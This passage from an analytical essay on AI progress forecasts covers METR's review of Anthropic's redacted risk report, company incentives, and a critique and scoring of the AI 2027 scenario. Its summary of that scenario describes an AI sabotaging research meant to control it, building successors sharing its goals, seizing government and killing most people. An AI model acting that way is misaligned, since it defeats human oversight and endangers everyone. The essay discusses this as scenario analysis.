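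On the same day, METR published a review of the risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

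"Less than two" is true of 1.97, but a reader could just as easily have imagined 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking the models had not.

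Outsiders cannot judge this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The missing material includes Anthropic's forecasts of how future models will perform, which the November 10 decision depends on. METR could state its conclusions and say which ones relied on redacted evidence, so readers know roughly what is missing.

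### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. An internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing and organizational investment.

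Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, sounded much less cautious in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's article *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Both accounts could be true. Chipmakers needed ever more researchers to keep Moore's law going, and if AI research is also getting harder, help from AI could be essential just to keep progress steady. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer work in mind than the October report covered. But in October the company explained its best result without mentioning self-improvement, so its own two accounts leave very different impressions of what was happening there.

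### What a company gains from each answer

Investors reward fast progress. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry, interprets Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement and its position as expecting to lose to rivals without it. A company with that plan and hundreds of billions of dollars in computing bills has an obvious reason to forecast that progress will accelerate. Electric utilities also earned more when they forecast high demand, but they could charge their customers for errors. AI companies' shareholders and lenders will bear much of the loss if AI revenue disappoints.

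Companies also have reasons to sound modest. A company that says AI is speeding up its own development invites regulation, alerts competitors and may frighten the public. The August report fits this explanation, since Anthropic gave the public a less alarming description than its private figures supported.

Anthropic has not reserved its claims of fast progress for investors. Fortune (2026) reported that in June, while the company was preparing to go public, two members of its staff publicly described how much faster its engineers had become and urged an industry-wide pause. Anthropic's original filing in October also contained some 90 pages on risks, including "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the filing plays down the danger.

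Legal liability is a simpler explanation for the November announcement. American companies can be liable for leaving important facts out of a prospectus, so Anthropic's lawyers had reason to disclose the threshold whether it attracted investors or worried them. Anthropic also had three more months of data than in August, and METR's estimate of the acceleration was close to two. The dates, the wording and the gap between the private and public reports are on record, but any claim about motive is inferred from them.

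Few people outside the companies can check these forecasts. The cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard warning that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged its accuracy. Outside researchers can test public models but cannot see unreleased ones. Epoch AI tested public models and found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that progress in the public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by a return to the old rate, while the internal models show a sustained acceleration. He wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

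METR saw more than any other outsider, but only because Anthropic allowed it to. It also relies on AI companies for access and free use of their models, which could make it reluctant to offend them. There is little sign of that so far. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR wider access that summer.

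METR has also seen some of Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Once that model exists, METR could compare the forecasts with the results and publish the size and direction of the errors, even if Anthropic keeps the figures secret.

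## AI 2027 and scenarios written for governments and the public

AI companies keep most of their forecasts of future models secret. The best-known public forecast of the same period, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, is free to read, and no client commissioned it. Published in April 2025, it describes month by month how AI might overtake people at every mental task by the end of 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

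The group is a nonprofit that accepts donations, and its *About Us* page names no funders. Kokotajlo had already written a similar scenario in 2021, before the organization existed. He developed his method before anyone was buying it and took it with him from job to job, as one would expect if forecasters' own ideas drive the field. But in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety, Lifland says that the authors wanted to give other researchers something concrete to dispute. They also wanted to reach a wide audience, because a story feels more real than an abstract argument.

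### A story with two endings

The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In early 2026 its AI speeds up its progress on algorithms by 50 percent. In February 2027 China steals the company's latest model. By March OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. The copies help automate the rest of AI research, which leads to superintelligence by December. Meanwhile, staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. Somebody leaks a memo about this to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

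In one ending of AI 2027, the company keeps racing China. The AI builds successors that share its goals, comes to run most of the government and economy, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company uses its lead of a few months to build a safer design and keeps control, although it never has time to be sure the design works.

The authors considered the race ending more likely. Lifland says they added the other ending partly to show what success would require, and partly because a single ending would have made them look too confident. They had tried to write a version in which the world slowed down long enough to be safe, but could not find political assumptions that seemed realistic. Shell's planners would have recognized this use of a scenario, in which the authors learn from failing to write one.

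### From coding to superintelligence

Several quantitative forecasts accompany the story. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder. It defines this as an AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

Their simpler method extends the trend in METR's time horizons. In March 2025 the best model could complete 15-minute tasks with 80 percent reliability. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a ten-year horizon on METR's tasks, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. They assumed the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, then adjusted for the time needed to make the AI cheap and fast and for the help AI would give to research along the way.

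*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts from the superhuman coder. Research speeds up much less than coding does, because researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. Suppose a project takes 80 days of coding and 20 days of everything else. If AI does the coding 100 times faster, the project takes about 21 days instead of 100, which is about five times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of how much a superhuman coder would speed up progress in AI software is also five times.

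They then estimate how long people would need to reach the next milestone without help from AI or more computing power. AI shortens this time, and it helps more as it improves. If the speed-up grows exponentially from *m*₀ to *m*₁ over work that would take people *Y* years, the work takes

*t* = (*Y*/*m*₀) × (1 − *m*₀/*m*₁) / ln(*m*₁/*m*₀)

The table applies this formula to their central estimates.

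| Next milestone | Time for people alone | Speed-up from AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best human AI researcher, but faster | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 4.8 months |
| AI is vastly better than any human AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 3.6 months |
| AI is vastly better than people at every mental task | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 1.9 months |

In this calculation, 118 years of human research fit into about ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, which also varies the estimates, gives a median of about a year. But the estimates are extremely uncertain. For the last step, their 80 percent interval for people working without AI runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Even at 2,000 times the speed, a million years of work would take at least 500 years. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

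### A curve that reaches infinity

The main technical criticism came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) examined the forecast of the superhuman coder, especially the shape of its growth curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had given a 40 to 45 percent probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, even an infinite number of doublings takes only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at the end of 2028, whatever its initial length.

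The next table shows how long the horizon takes to reach ten working years, before any help from AI research. One row starts from the actual 15 minutes and the other from an absurdly low 15 nanoseconds, a value a Reddit user had tried in the authors' code.

| Horizon in March 2025 | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months (2031) | 37 months (2028) |
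| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months (2044) | 45 months (2028) |

On the accelerating curve, a starting point 60 billion times lower delays the result by only eight months. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The forecast thus depended heavily on an assumption about the curve's shape that could not be tested with the data.

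The authors paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. One mistake was a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before a superhuman coder existed. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, they report that, with Lifland's inputs, the corrections moved this model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to 30 percent.

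But they defended the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. They argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, and that a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. titotal doubts that an infinite horizon makes sense. Even if it does, the argument shows only that growth must speed up at some point, not that this had begun by 2025 or that each doubling should take 10 percent less time.

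Later measurements fall between the two curves. By November 2026, the steady curve implied 4.4 doublings and the accelerating one 5.6. The longest time horizon at 50 percent reliability had grown from about one hour to 27 hours, or 4.8 doublings, although METR had changed its tasks between measurements.

### Keeping score

Even at publication, 2027 was earlier than most of the authors' central estimates. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder, after allowing for factors outside the models, was 2030, and Jurkovic's was 2028. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave 2033. When the writing began in 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could automate all human work was 2027. His median moved later before publication, but the story kept its dates because, as Lifland told AXRP, changing them would have taken a great deal of work. Each month in the story depended on the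 one before, which made it much harder to revise than a single forecast.

The story is detailed enough to be checked against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated how fast events were moving as a percentage of the story's pace. In the story, for example, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so on this measure events moved at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

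Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. To keep these from dominating the result, the authors combined the predictions within each category before combining the categories, which gave a pace of about 65 percent. A plain average of all 15 would have given 75 percent, and the median was 84 percent.

In August 2026 the group repeated the exercise and estimated that progress was at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. It had dropped some old predictions, such as test scores for mid-2025. In the scenario, AI takes over coding about 21 months after publication. At 75 percent of that pace, it would take 28 months, until August 2027.

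The average hides large differences between predictions. In the story, the leading company's revenue reaches an annual rate of $55 billion by the end of 2026, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was already equivalent to $68 billion a year. But China had not merged its AI projects into one, and results had hardly changed in the survey chosen to measure public concern about AI. Using a single pace also assumes that events are following the story's path and differ only in speed. A single pace could not describe a future in which AI became excellent at coding but remained poor at choosing experiments.

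The team behind *AI 2027* has since moved its dates both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the models behind *AI 2027* had. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes deliberately conservative assumptions and gives a later date for a harder milestone.

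The biggest change came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. All of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, gave this only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

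This may be right, but it relies heavily on an estimate for one company, and METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace plausible. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published quickly and may have made modeling errors. Three months earlier, events had been running behind the scenario on a broader set of measures.

The new dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The group adopted this condition in August, after finding that its forecasters had not all been answering the same question. The condition makes the dates projections, like the ones population offices publish, so if a predicted event doesn't happen on time because a government intervened, that will not count as an error.

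### What officials could take from it

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Asked whether the United States might pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not do the same, a problem the committee in the story also faces.

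The authors also reached officials directly. They have run a four-hour role-playing exercise based on the story more than 30 times, with congressional staff among the players. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, says more than 200 people have taken part. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. This is good evidence that officials know the scenario, but it does not show that the scenario changed any of their decisions.

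Some readers may have taken AI 2027 for a firmer prediction than it was. If a story has ten independent details and each has an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 11 percent. Yet details tend to make a story more convincing. In a 1982 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break alone.

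Lifland accepts that many of the details are unlikely, and recalls giving the particular goals of the story's AI perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance. But leaving out everything unlikely would also mislead. If an extraordinary event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, the chance of at least one in two years is 52 percent, yet a story that always chooses the most likely outcome for each month would include none. In November 2025, after the vice president had already read the scenario, the authors added a note to the front page saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were later.

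AI 2027 defends its detail by arguing that concrete predictions let people see years later who was right. It also offered $100 for every error found and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. This defense works well for the numbers up to 2026, which anyone can check, and for the models, whose published code let critics find a bug. It doesn't work for the endings, because a reader who waits to see whether the race ending is right will find out too late to act on it.

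The *AI 2027* team also considers it worse to expect human-level AI too late than too early. In their reply to titotal, they write that people must not be confident that human-level AI is far away, or they risk being caught off guard. Someone who holds this view has a reason to write about an early year, much as Shell's planners had a reason to show governments the crisis scenario. *AI 2027* states that it is not a recommendation, but the group's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026, presents what the group calls the least bad plan it knows of.

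### Five British futures for 2030

The British government's scenarios for AI look very different. In 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030. It began with five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Even two possibilities for each would produce 32 combinations, so the office had to choose which to write up.

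In one scenario, highly autonomous open-source models cause unpredictable harm. In another, companies automate jobs and provoke a public backlash. In a third, criminals and hostile states have many moderately capable systems. In a fourth, a company releases what may be human-level AI, and in the last, AI falls short of expectations. None of the scenarios includes a probability or a month-by-month timetable.

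This suits a customer made up of many departments. The employment ministry can plan for lost jobs and the interior ministry for crime, and neither has to accept the other's view of where AI is heading. A published probability of disaster would probably have started an argument about the number and committed ministers to a view they might not share. Shell had left out probabilities for a similar reason, since its managers had to agree before they could act.

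The AI Futures Project didn't have to reconcile the views of different departments. It needed attention, which favors one dramatic story, and it wanted others to be able to check its reasoning, which favors dates and numbers. A minister deciding how much to spend on AI safety gets a clearer warning from *AI 2027* than from the British scenarios, but could easily prepare for only one future. The British scenarios protect against that, but don't help the minister decide how much to spend on each possibility.

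It is also much harder to score. In the scenario where AI disappoints, the technology has barely moved beyond the chatbots of 2023 by the end of the decade, but AI had already progressed well past that by 2026. Because the office never said how likely this scenario was, nobody can tell whether including it was a misjudgment or a sensible precaution.
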